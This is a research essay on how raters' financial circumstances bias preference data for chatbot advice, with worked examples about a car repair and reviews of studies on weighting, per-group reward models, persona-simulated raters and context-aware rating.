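| Should a chatbot tell users that they ought to have saved? | Authority, or extension | A representative sample of the public, or the developer if it takes responsibility |
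| Should the tone be chatty or formal? | Extension | Raters who follow the developer's style |

Only two of the four rows require a sample that mirrors a population, and the two populations differ. The division also costs more than asking which answer is better, and someone still has to decide how much a practical but condescending answer should lose for its tone. Coyne acknowledges that problem and points out that a single overall rating already contains such a decision implicitly.

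### Preferences learned from poverty

Poverty may affect what people want as well as what they know. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defines adaptive preferences as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what seems possible. A rater whose employers have always refused pay advances may dislike any answer that suggests asking for one, even when the user's employer would agree.

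LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, traces the idea through several writers. Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In his account, this happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Amartya Sen worried about people who are hungry, ill and badly housed but say they are satisfied because they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

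The two mechanisms could affect ratings differently. A rater with sour grapes might reject a good suggestion. A rater who is grateful for small mercies might give both answers high marks, which would raise scores on a scale from 1 to 100 but might not change which answer the rater picks when choosing between them.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) extends the objection to AI. A system that follows people's preferences may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination, and the result may be neither ethical nor prudent. On this view, even a representative pool of raters could teach a chatbot to expect too little for poor people.

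Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of British people born in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark reviewed evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* also uses the example of young people who turned down higher education. It is hard to tell from outside whether each of them talked themselves out of wanting a degree or correctly judged that they would be happier without one.

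Serene Khader proposes a stricter test, under which a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. Khader also warns that outsiders can mistake a real constraint for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off, or fail to recognize a good life in another class or culture.

Suppose a poor rater prefers a payday loan to asking the landlord for more time. She may know that landlords like hers begin eviction after one missed payment. If so, a designer who concludes that poverty has made her accept bad loans would discard the knowledge the company hired her for. In Khader's approach, someone who suspects an adaptive preference first discusses it with the people who hold it. The nearest equivalent in rating work is to ask raters to explain their choices.

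Adaptive preferences therefore weaken the case for treating poor raters' choices as proof of what is good for poor users. They cast much less doubt on what those raters report about landlords, garages and employers. They also don't justify keeping a pool of mostly well-off raters, because experience also shapes the expectations of a person who has always had a credit card. Breakey notes that few writers would ignore adaptive preferences altogether.

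### Which population?

"Users" could mean the people who use a chatbot now, the people who might use it, or everyone its advice affects. In the earlier invented example, a pool in which two thirds of raters have degrees matches the share of messages that graduates send. But it has a third more graduates than a pool that counts each user once, and twice as many as a cross-section of adults.

Weighting raters by how many messages each group of users sends gives the heaviest users the most influence. This might suit a company that wants to please its best customers, but writing forty prompts a day about spreadsheets doesn't give someone a stronger claim to decide what counts as good advice on rent.

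Counting each current user once also leaves out people who stopped using the chatbot because its advice didn't suit them. Suppose that many poor people tried it, received advice that assumed savings they didn't have, and quit. A pool of raters matched to the remaining users would include few people like them, so the raters might approve of the advice that drove them away. Including possible users would avoid this, but some of them would be people who will never want the product.

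The broadest group that raters could be matched to is everyone the advice affects. This would include the coworker whom the car owner asks for a lift and the landlord whose tenant withholds rent. No census lists these people, and their interests may conflict with the user's. Someone would have to decide whether landlords should help choose the advice that tenants get.

The right target may also change with the subject. People who ask how to get through nine days on $140 are probably much poorer than users in general. A developer could use one target for questions about debt and another for questions about holidays, but it would need to know something about the finances of the people who ask each kind. Collecting that information would create a privacy problem.

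### Quotas and weights

Stratified sampling divides the target population into groups and recruits a set number of raters from each. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used it for their British and American samples, which they matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Meta researchers, introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries. The researchers balanced parts of it on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region. A separate survey in the same project matched its participants on those two as well.

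A pool of raters can match the census on several traits and still contain almost nobody who has recently run out of money. Developers can add class to the quotas, but this multiplies the number of groups. Three income brackets, three levels of education, four age groups and two genders make 72 combinations. With 30 raters in each, the developer would need 2,160 people, some of them in combinations that are hard to find.

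Quotas also can't make recruits typical of their group. Poor people recruited through a website that pays for online tasks will mostly have a laptop and free evenings, and their problems may differ from those of poor people with neither.

Post-stratification works on ratings that the developer already has. Each rating from group s gets the weight:

weight = P/S

P is the group's share of the target population, and S is its share of the pool. Suppose the earlier pool of 80% financially secure and 20% insecure raters gave 1,000 ratings of the two car-repair answers, while the target population is 40% secure and 60% insecure. Each rating from a secure rater gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each rating from an insecure rater gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 800 ratings from secure raters count as 400, and the 200 from insecure raters count as 600. Answer A's share of the choices falls from 61% to 43%,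 the same as in a pool that was 40% secure.

The weights don't add information about insecure people, and unequal weights reduce the effective sample size:

effective sample = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights) = 1,000²/(800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

Weighting halves the data's precision, making margins of error about 40% wider than with 1,000 ratings from a pool that already had the right mix. In practice the loss could be larger. If only ten people supplied the 200 insecure ratings, each would account for 6% of the weighted total, including any who misread the question or had one unlucky experience with an employer.

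Weighting also works only if raters are grouped by the trait that divides their preferences. Suppose the developer recorded education instead of financial security, and 20% of both graduates and non-graduates in the pool were financially insecure. Doubling the weight of non-graduates would leave the weighted pool 20% insecure, and A would still get 61% of the choices. This is a practical concern because some raters have degrees but low pay.

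### A simulation with tweets

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting in a simulation. The method, PAIR, multiplies the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and copies each rating that many times. In the car-repair pool, doubling the weights of 0.5 and 3 would give 1 and 6. Each secure rating would appear once and each insecure rating six times, so the dataset would contain 800 secure ratings and 1,200 insecure ones.

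The researchers started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled as offensive or not. They then simulated a population split evenly between lenient raters, who were less likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and strict raters, who were more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. One training set had six ratings per tweet from each type, and another had six from lenient raters but only three from strict ones. The researchers used PAIR to balance the second set by copying the three strict ratings.

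For offensive language, the repair worked well on calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probability matches the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced data were less well calibrated as the two types of rater grew further apart, but models trained on the repaired data did about as well as those trained on the balanced data. The mix of raters hardly affected the accuracy of models' yes-or-no answers, so a developer that checked only accuracy would have seen little reason to correct the pool.

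For hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of labels, the results were unstable, and the repaired data improved neither calibration nor accuracy. Eckman and colleagues suggest that there were too few positive labels for the mix of raters to matter much. The repaired data did seem to help on tweets that 40% to 60% of people had labeled as hate speech.

That last result is encouraging for the car-repair answers, because a small change in the mix of raters is most likely to reverse a preference when opinion is almost evenly split. Real class differences would be harder to correct, because in the simulation each rater's type was known exactly and shifted judgments of nearly every tweet by the same amount. A rater's bank balance may affect opinions about wage advances but not about poems.

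### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues examined how the choice of raters affects people outside the pool. They took the chatbot, out of 21, that a sample of PRISM's participants rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. They repeated this with random samples of 10 to 100 people, and with samples of 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old.

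Smaller samples of raters were more likely to pick a chatbot that people liked less. In the American data, samples of men picked worse chatbots for the population as a whole than representative samples did. Samples of white people picked chatbots that were better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white. This may be because white Americans were the majority, so a sample of them identified the majority's favorite more reliably.

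The same could happen with class. Suppose financially secure users would rate chatbot X at 80 and chatbot Y at 70, while insecure users would rate them 40 and 65. If 80% of users are secure, X has the higher average rating, 72 to 69, although insecure users would rate it 25 points lower than Y and secure users only 10 points higher. If 40% are secure, Y has the higher average, 67 to 56. A developer that chose X and reported only the average would hide the insecure users' loss.

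Kirk and colleagues didn't test samples restricted by class, and their participants chose between finished chatbots instead of training one. They also found that no chatbot could satisfy most Americans, since even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice out of four. Changing the pool of raters changes which people get their preferred chatbot, but most people would still prefer a different one.

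### When all the answers are alike

Raters can choose only between the answers they are shown. Suppose a model recommends an emergency fund in 90% of its answers to the car owner and a plan for this week in the other 10%. If a developer samples two answers independently, both will be of the same kind 82% of the time. Even if every rater had been broke, they would then spend most of their time deciding which emergency-fund answer is better written.

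*Cultivating Pluralism* provides evidence of this problem. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values, including "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward self-expression and secular values, and their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

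On average, only 30% of sets of four independently sampled answers included at least one that favored survival values. The researchers then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the figure to 53%.

The change made a large difference to training. The researchers had a model play a rater who consistently preferred one kind of value, then trained chat models on its choices. Training on ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models, barely moved the chat models toward that value. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same model served as both rater and judge, the test shows what models can learn from the data but not whether real people were happier with the result.

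Survival values are also different from low income. A rich person can care most about security, and the car owner may care a great deal about her independence. But a developer could use the same method to get answers for different financial circumstances, such as one for a person with savings, one for a person with good credit but no savings, and one for a person with neither. Poorer raters could then choose an answer that fits their circumstances. The developer would need to check the extra answers, because adding a bad option such as the payday loan can change how a reward model ranks the others even if no rater changes their mind.

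### A reward model for each group

Quotas and weights still produce one score for everyone. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed how this affects a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's. They had GPT-4 play both groups of raters and trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the two.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
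|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the first step away from an even split.

The researchers' alternative trains a separate reward model for each group, and it doesn't need to know who belongs to which:

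1. Start with two reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the model that better predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of its own raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

In the experiments, the method sorted all the simulated raters into the correct groups after four rounds. The chat model then trains on the score of whichever group it serves worst, and switches when another group falls behind. This follows the egalitarian principle that a society should raise the position of its worst-off members. Group size no longer matters, so a minority of 5% gets the same protection as one of 45%.

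In one test, a chat model trained with Chakraborty and colleagues' method beat its starting version in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's taste and 60.0% judged by the other's. Ordinary training on a pool split ten to one between the groups scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have used an evenly split pool for their own method. Ordinary training on such a pool scored 56.0% and 52.0%, which makes the method's advantage smaller. The test also used only 50 prompts.

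Another difficulty is that the method groups raters by taste rather than class. It might divide real raters into those who like long answers and those who like short ones, with rich and poor in both groups. Grouping them also requires many choices from each rater. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, and only a few of those would concern money.

The meaning of "worst served" is also unclear. In the car-repair example, secure raters' choices imply that A scores 0.85 points above B, and insecure raters' choices imply that B scores 1.10 points above A. If each group's less-preferred answer scores zero, the two groups do equally well when the chat model writes A 56% of the time. But adding ten points to both of the secure group's scores would fit its choices just as well. The insecure group would then always be worst off, and the chat model would learn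 to write B every time. Someone has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, because the ratings don't contain that information.

A 56% chance of being told to use a credit card is also a poor compromise for someone who doesn't have one. Chakraborty and colleagues' method did better in an example where one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, because a review can be both. A car-repair answer may also be able to suit both groups, by starting with the plan for this week and mentioning the emergency fund in the last sentence. If no single answer suits both, the chat model has to respond to what each user says about their situation. Chakraborty and colleagues' method also takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation.

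Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that Coyne discusses, makes the choice of raters explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a text, and the developer then decides which kinds of people make up the "jury" and in what proportions. A developer could use a jury of mostly financially insecure raters for questions about debt and a representative one for questions about politics. The developer would have to record raters' finances and openly state the makeup of each jury.

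### Models posing as low-income raters

Two studies from 2026 suggest that telling a model to judge answers as a rater with a low income often doesn't work. If it did, developers could fill any quota of raters more cheaply, and in an afternoon.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models' judgments of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were with those of human raters. When the models were given no description of a rater, their judgments were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Replacing a mixed pool of raters with an ordinary AI judge may therefore make the judgments less representative. However, the education result varied by task. On offensiveness, most of the models tuned to follow instructions were closest to people with no more than a high-school education.

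Descriptions such as "you are Black" or "you have a college degree" had almost no effect on these tuned models on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The models' ratings moved closer to those of white people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They moved away from those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but models told they were Black raised their scores by 0.080. Women's average was almost the same as everyone's, but models told they were women raised their scores by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions triggered stereotypes. They suspect that the later tuning is responsible, because models that had only learned to continue text improved for every group.

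Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open chat models descriptions of real Americans who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. Across more than 70,000 answers, the descriptions did not clearly improve the overall match between the models' answers and those people's answers, and often made it significantly worse. The match changed little for most questions, but the distortions were much larger for a few questions and underrepresented groups.

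The small gain for people with a high-school education is the most hopeful result for simulating class. But Occhipinti and colleagues didn't test income, and they left out people who hadn't finished high school because there were too few of them. Judging politeness is also very different from knowing how a garage treats a customer who can't pay. A model simulating a poor rater might choose B because its training data included accurate accounts of living on $140, or because it reproduces the assumption that poor people want whatever is cheapest. To find out which, a developer would need real low-income raters to judge the same pairs and explain their choices, and it could then train on those ratings directly.

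## Would telling raters about the user's limits improve their judgments?

Telling raters what a user can afford would probably correct some of their mistakes about which advice the user can follow. It is less likely to change their view of what the user needs or deserves, and it could make some raters stricter. Developers could provide this information without recruiting new raters or weighting existing ones by class.

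Constraint-aware preference collection means collecting ratings from people who know or share the user's limits on money, time and access. The term covers several changes to the rating task and isn't the name of an established method. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) describes a similar technique, which gives a reward model a written context along with the prompt, but it isn't specifically about money.

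A developer could change the task by showing raters the user's budget, deadlines and obligations; asking people to rate answers to their own problems; having raters score feasibility separately from tone and correctness; or finding out what happened after users followed the advice.

### Showing raters the user's situation

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) started with 3,580 questions from datasets used to test models. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the questions left out something important. For example, a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary didn't mention the traveler's budget. The models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers for each imaginary user.

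Human raters then compared answers from three pairs of chat models. Before choosing, raters who saw the context checked whether each answer met each of the user's requirements. They agreed with one another about 3 to 9 percentage points more often than raters without the context, although only the largest increase was statistically significant. They also relied less on surface features such as style when explaining their choices.

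Telling only the raters about the context never changed which chat model won. Without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters had the context, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. When the chat models had it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Raters who know that a user has $140 to live on can't choose a plan for that budget if the model wasn't given that figure and didn't write such a plan.

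The study provides only weak evidence about income. A model acting as judge rated GPT-4o's ordinary answers as best suited to people with middle to high incomes, but its ratings on 25 such questions correlated at only 0.276 with those of human raters.

### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They asked professionals with experience in health care or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 details, including income, debts, savings, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as unstable work, debt and little support.

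GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 general questions about health and money without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. GPT-5's results were typical.

| GPT-5's answers | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
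| Health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |

One highly vulnerable client, James, is a single father who earns $18,000 a year from gig work, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards. Asked what to do with a small inheritance, a model recommended putting it all in a savings account while deciding, before mentioning paying off expensive debts. Kempermann and colleagues point out that his cards charge over 20% interest, while savings earn about 4%. He would lose about $47 for each month he kept $3,500 in savings instead of paying off the cards, so the harm depends on how long he takes to decide.

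The drop in scores may partly come from the instructions to o3. When o3 had the client's details, it could take off a point for high vulnerability and add a point for low vulnerability. This rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop. No human raters checked the scores, so the experiment shows only how one model's judgments change with more information. People with postgraduate degrees invented the vulnerable clients, and they may have left out constraints that James would have mentioned.

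In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five details about the client to the question. On money questions, five details shrank the gap between the generic and client-specific scores for highly vulnerable clients from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. On health questions the gap shrank less, from 2.2 to 1.4 points for Claude and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that adding context to prompts isn't enough. But on money questions it closed about half the gap or more, and the remaining gap is smaller than the one point o3 could deduct for vulnerability.

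### Rating answers to your own problem

The car owner could rate the two answers herself. She knows whether she has a credit card, and she doesn't have to imagine how it feels to ask her boss for money.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows that researchers can get many people to discuss their own problems with a model. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Of the people who discussed a problem and whose personal details GPT-4o could access, 77.7% later reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had no access to those details.

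People may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in its ordinary style, as a friend, and as a therapist. Its replies as a friend more often endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame or what had gone wrong. A majority of ordinary raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified. Ordinary raters also found the three styles similarly helpful.

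Those raters were reading about strangers' troubles, and someone involved in the argument might notice even less. If the car owner is angry with her boss, she might prefer an answer that takes her side over one that helps her ask for an advance.

This approach also needs people who have the problem themselves. If few raters in the pool have ever run out of money, few will ask a question like the car owner's.

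### A score for feasibility

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores feasibility separately. The paper is mainly about goal displacement, in which a model offers comfort or encouragement instead of the help the user asked for. Of the benchmark's 230 requests for advice, 130 include a hard constraint, defined as "a factual, legal, medical, physical, or financial condition" that makes the user's goal infeasible, dangerous or illegal.

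Raters give each answer three separate scores from 0 to 3, for how far it advances the user's goal, how it handles the hard constraint (feasibility), and how much useful content it replaces with comfort. The feasibility scale is below.

| Score | Treatment of the constraint |
|---|---|
| 0, ignored | The advice proceeds as if the constraint didn't exist |
| 1, minimized | The answer mentions the constraint but plays it down |
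| 2, acknowledged | The answer names the constraint as a real barrier, but the advice may still be impractical |
| 3, integrated | The answer names the constraint and adjusts the advice to it |

Raters see a list of the constraints in each request. They must not add their own, but they can flag a request if the list seems incomplete. Two outside raters recruited through Prolific agreed closely on feasibility, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. People can therefore apply the scale consistently once someone has listed the constraints.

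To apply it to the car-repair answers, suppose B opens with "You are $460 short" and A contains only its two suggestions. Their scores depend on the list.

| Listed facts about the car owner | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| She has $140 for nine days and needs the car to keep her job | 0 | 3 |
| She also has no credit card | 0 | 3 |
| Her employer also refuses advances, and her coworkers live across town | 0 | 2 |
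| She has $140, but also an interest-free card with $1,000 of unused credit | Not scored | Not scored |

The emergency fund closely resembles the benchmark's example of a 0, which is telling someone without savings to set money aside every month. A rater might give A a 1 in the first row, because recommending a card hints that she can't pay in cash. But Ariel and Laban tell raters to choose the lower of two neighboring scores when unsure. In the third row, B still mentions the shortage, but paying in instalments is its only suggestion that might work.

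In the last row, her lack of cash no longer prevents the repair, so raters have no hard constraint to score. Answer A may now be better, because she could pay for the repair today. Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of influence over the ratings. If a writer with three credit cards forgets to mention that the car owner has none, a rater who notices the omission can only flag the request.

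### How the models did

Two raters scored 4,134 answers from 18 models. On the requests with hard constraints, comfort replaced much of the useful content in 37.7% of answers from Llama 3 8B and in none from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell from 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Across all models, it was 3.8% on financial requests and 20.1% on educational ones.

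These rates don't measure feasibility. An answer full of practical steps can have no displacement even if every step requires a credit card. Ariel and Laban call an answer "feasibility-blind" if it gives good advice but ignores a crucial constraint. Answer A is feasibility-blind, so a model could write answers like it and still do very well on the headline measure.

The benchmark also shows that preference training can change how a model responds to people in trouble. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 on requests that combined a hard constraint with distress. The model gave comfort instead of help in 52.3% of answers both before and after training on example answers, but in only 13.8% after training on preferences. Two other models scored the answers.

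### Asking again after payday

Raters usually have to predict whether advice will work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested ratings given after the outcome was known. In their experiment, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

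| Chatbot's training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. Another model simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings used to train both chatbots.

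Simulation is easier for televisions, because a table of product features shows whether a purchase meets the requirement, than for the car owner, who has no such table to show whether a garage will let her pay in instalments. A model's simulation of her week might include a loan from her parents even if she can't borrow from them, which would hide the problem it should reveal.

Developers could instead ask real users what happened after they got advice. Luettgau and colleagues contacted their participants again after two to three weeks, and about 95% took part. Roughly three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. A follow-up with the car owner should therefore ask whether she followed the advice, and also whether the garage agreed, what the repair cost her and whether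 she kept her job.

Each user can report on only one answer, and luck affects the outcome, so a developer would need to give A or B at random to many people with similar problems. The people whose week went worst might also be the least likely to reply.

### Which mistakes could each change correct?

Raters might not know about a constraint, might misjudge a need, or might hold poorer people to a stricter moral standard. The table shows how each change would likely affect these errors. These are inferences from the psychological research, because nobody appears to have tested the changes with preference raters.

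| Change to the task | Unknown constraint | Misjudged need | Stricter moral standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user's limits | Corrected if the list includes it | Uncertain, because signs of poverty can make people think the user is tougher | Probably unchanged or worse |
| Rate answers to one's own problem | Corrected | Probably reduced | Probably reduced, though some people judge themselves harshly |
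| Score feasibility separately | Corrected if the list includes it | Little change | Kept out of the feasibility score, but not out of other scores |
| Ask what happened | Corrected, even if nobody had thought of it | Reduced if users report what a failure cost them | Little change, unless users do the rating |

Hagerty and Barasz's participants judged a purchase more strictly when they learned that the buyer had a low income, so the wording of what raters are told about a user could matter. A rater who reads "She has $140 and no credit card" can check each answer against those facts, whereas "she is poor" mostly encourages the rater to make assumptions about her.

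### Four objections

Users often don't state their limits. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that around 40% of the people who wrote prompts for Choukhmane and colleagues' study had less than $10,000 in savings, but few participants mentioned available cash. If raters see limits that are missing from the training prompt, the reward model can't learn when those limits matter. Suppose that 46% of people who ask about a car repair have a credit card, and that fully informed raters choose answer A for cardholders and answer B for everyone else. A reward model given only the question would score B about 0.16 points higher for everyone, including cardholders.

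The limits therefore have to appear in some training prompts too. When a prompt doesn't state them, raters could favor a short question about the missing fact or an answer that covers both cases, such as "If you have a card with enough credit, use it; if not, call the garage first."

Another objection is that income is private. Regular chatbot users in Kempermann and colleagues' survey ranked income as the detail they would be most likely to mention when asking about money, but a ranking doesn't show how many would mention it. Giving a model more personal information may also affect people's behavior. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days, and personalization affected their attitudes to sharing information and seeking advice.

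Developers can avoid much of this problem by showing raters invented users or asking for consent to use real ones. Chatbots can also ask for less information. The answer to "Could you pay $600 today?" reveals much less than a salary and is more useful for advice about the repair.

A model trained on users' limits might also stereotype poor people or suggest less ambitious goals to them. If someone on a low income asks how to become a nurse, it might suggest a job as a care assistant. Ariel and Laban's definition offers some protection, because a low income makes a nursing degree harder to afford but not impossible. Their goal score also measures whether an answer advances what the user asked for, rather than "a more comfortable goal". Raters could therefore give the care-assistant answer a low score and prefer one that explains how to get grants. Developers would still need to test the trained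 model for stereotypes.

Finally, answering questions takes effort. Malaviya and colleagues' models produced about nine follow-up questions per request, far more than someone who has to be at work tomorrow wants to answer. A chatbot could ask only the question most likely to change its advice, which for the car owner is whether she has a card. For raters, checking two answers against nine limits takes 18 judgments, and someone with five minutes per task may skip most of them. Listing only the two or three limits that rule out an answer would be more realistic.

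### Crossing raters' class with what they know

The simplest change is to show raters the user's limits, and researchers could test it without training a model. They could use the same kinds of questions as the experiment on raters' class proposed earlier, and the same two pools of raters, one financially secure and one insecure. They would remove the users' limits from the questions and prepare two answers to each, one that needs savings or credit and one that doesn't. A random half of each pool would see only the question, and the other half would also see the limits.

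Each rater would choose one of two answers, score both for feasibility and explain the choice in a sentence. The table shows three invented results, given as the percentage of choices favoring the answer that needs no savings or credit.

| Secure raters: question only → with limits | Insecure raters: question only → with limits | Class gap | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 70% | 65% → 75% | 25 → 5 points | Secure raters mostly lacked information |
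| 40% → 50% | 65% → 75% | 25 → 25 points | The gap comes from something else, such as views about need or responsibility |
| 40% → 40% | 65% → 85% | 25 → 45 points | Only insecure raters used the information |

In the first case, a developer could keep its raters and give them better information. In the second and third, it would also have to consider who does the rating. The written explanations would help distinguish a rater who thinks a wage advance is unrealistic from one who thinks the user should have saved.

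Another group of secure raters and another of insecure raters could be shown the question with only the words "This user has a low income" added. If they chose the practical answer less often than raters who saw just the question, the label itself would be making their judgments worse.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the class gap, researchers would need about 784 independent choices in each of the four main groups, twice as many per group as they would need to detect a 10-point gap between two groups. With 20 pairs per rater and the same correlation of 0.1 as before, the experiment would need about 114 raters per group, or 456 in total. The two groups that see only the income label would bring the total to 684.
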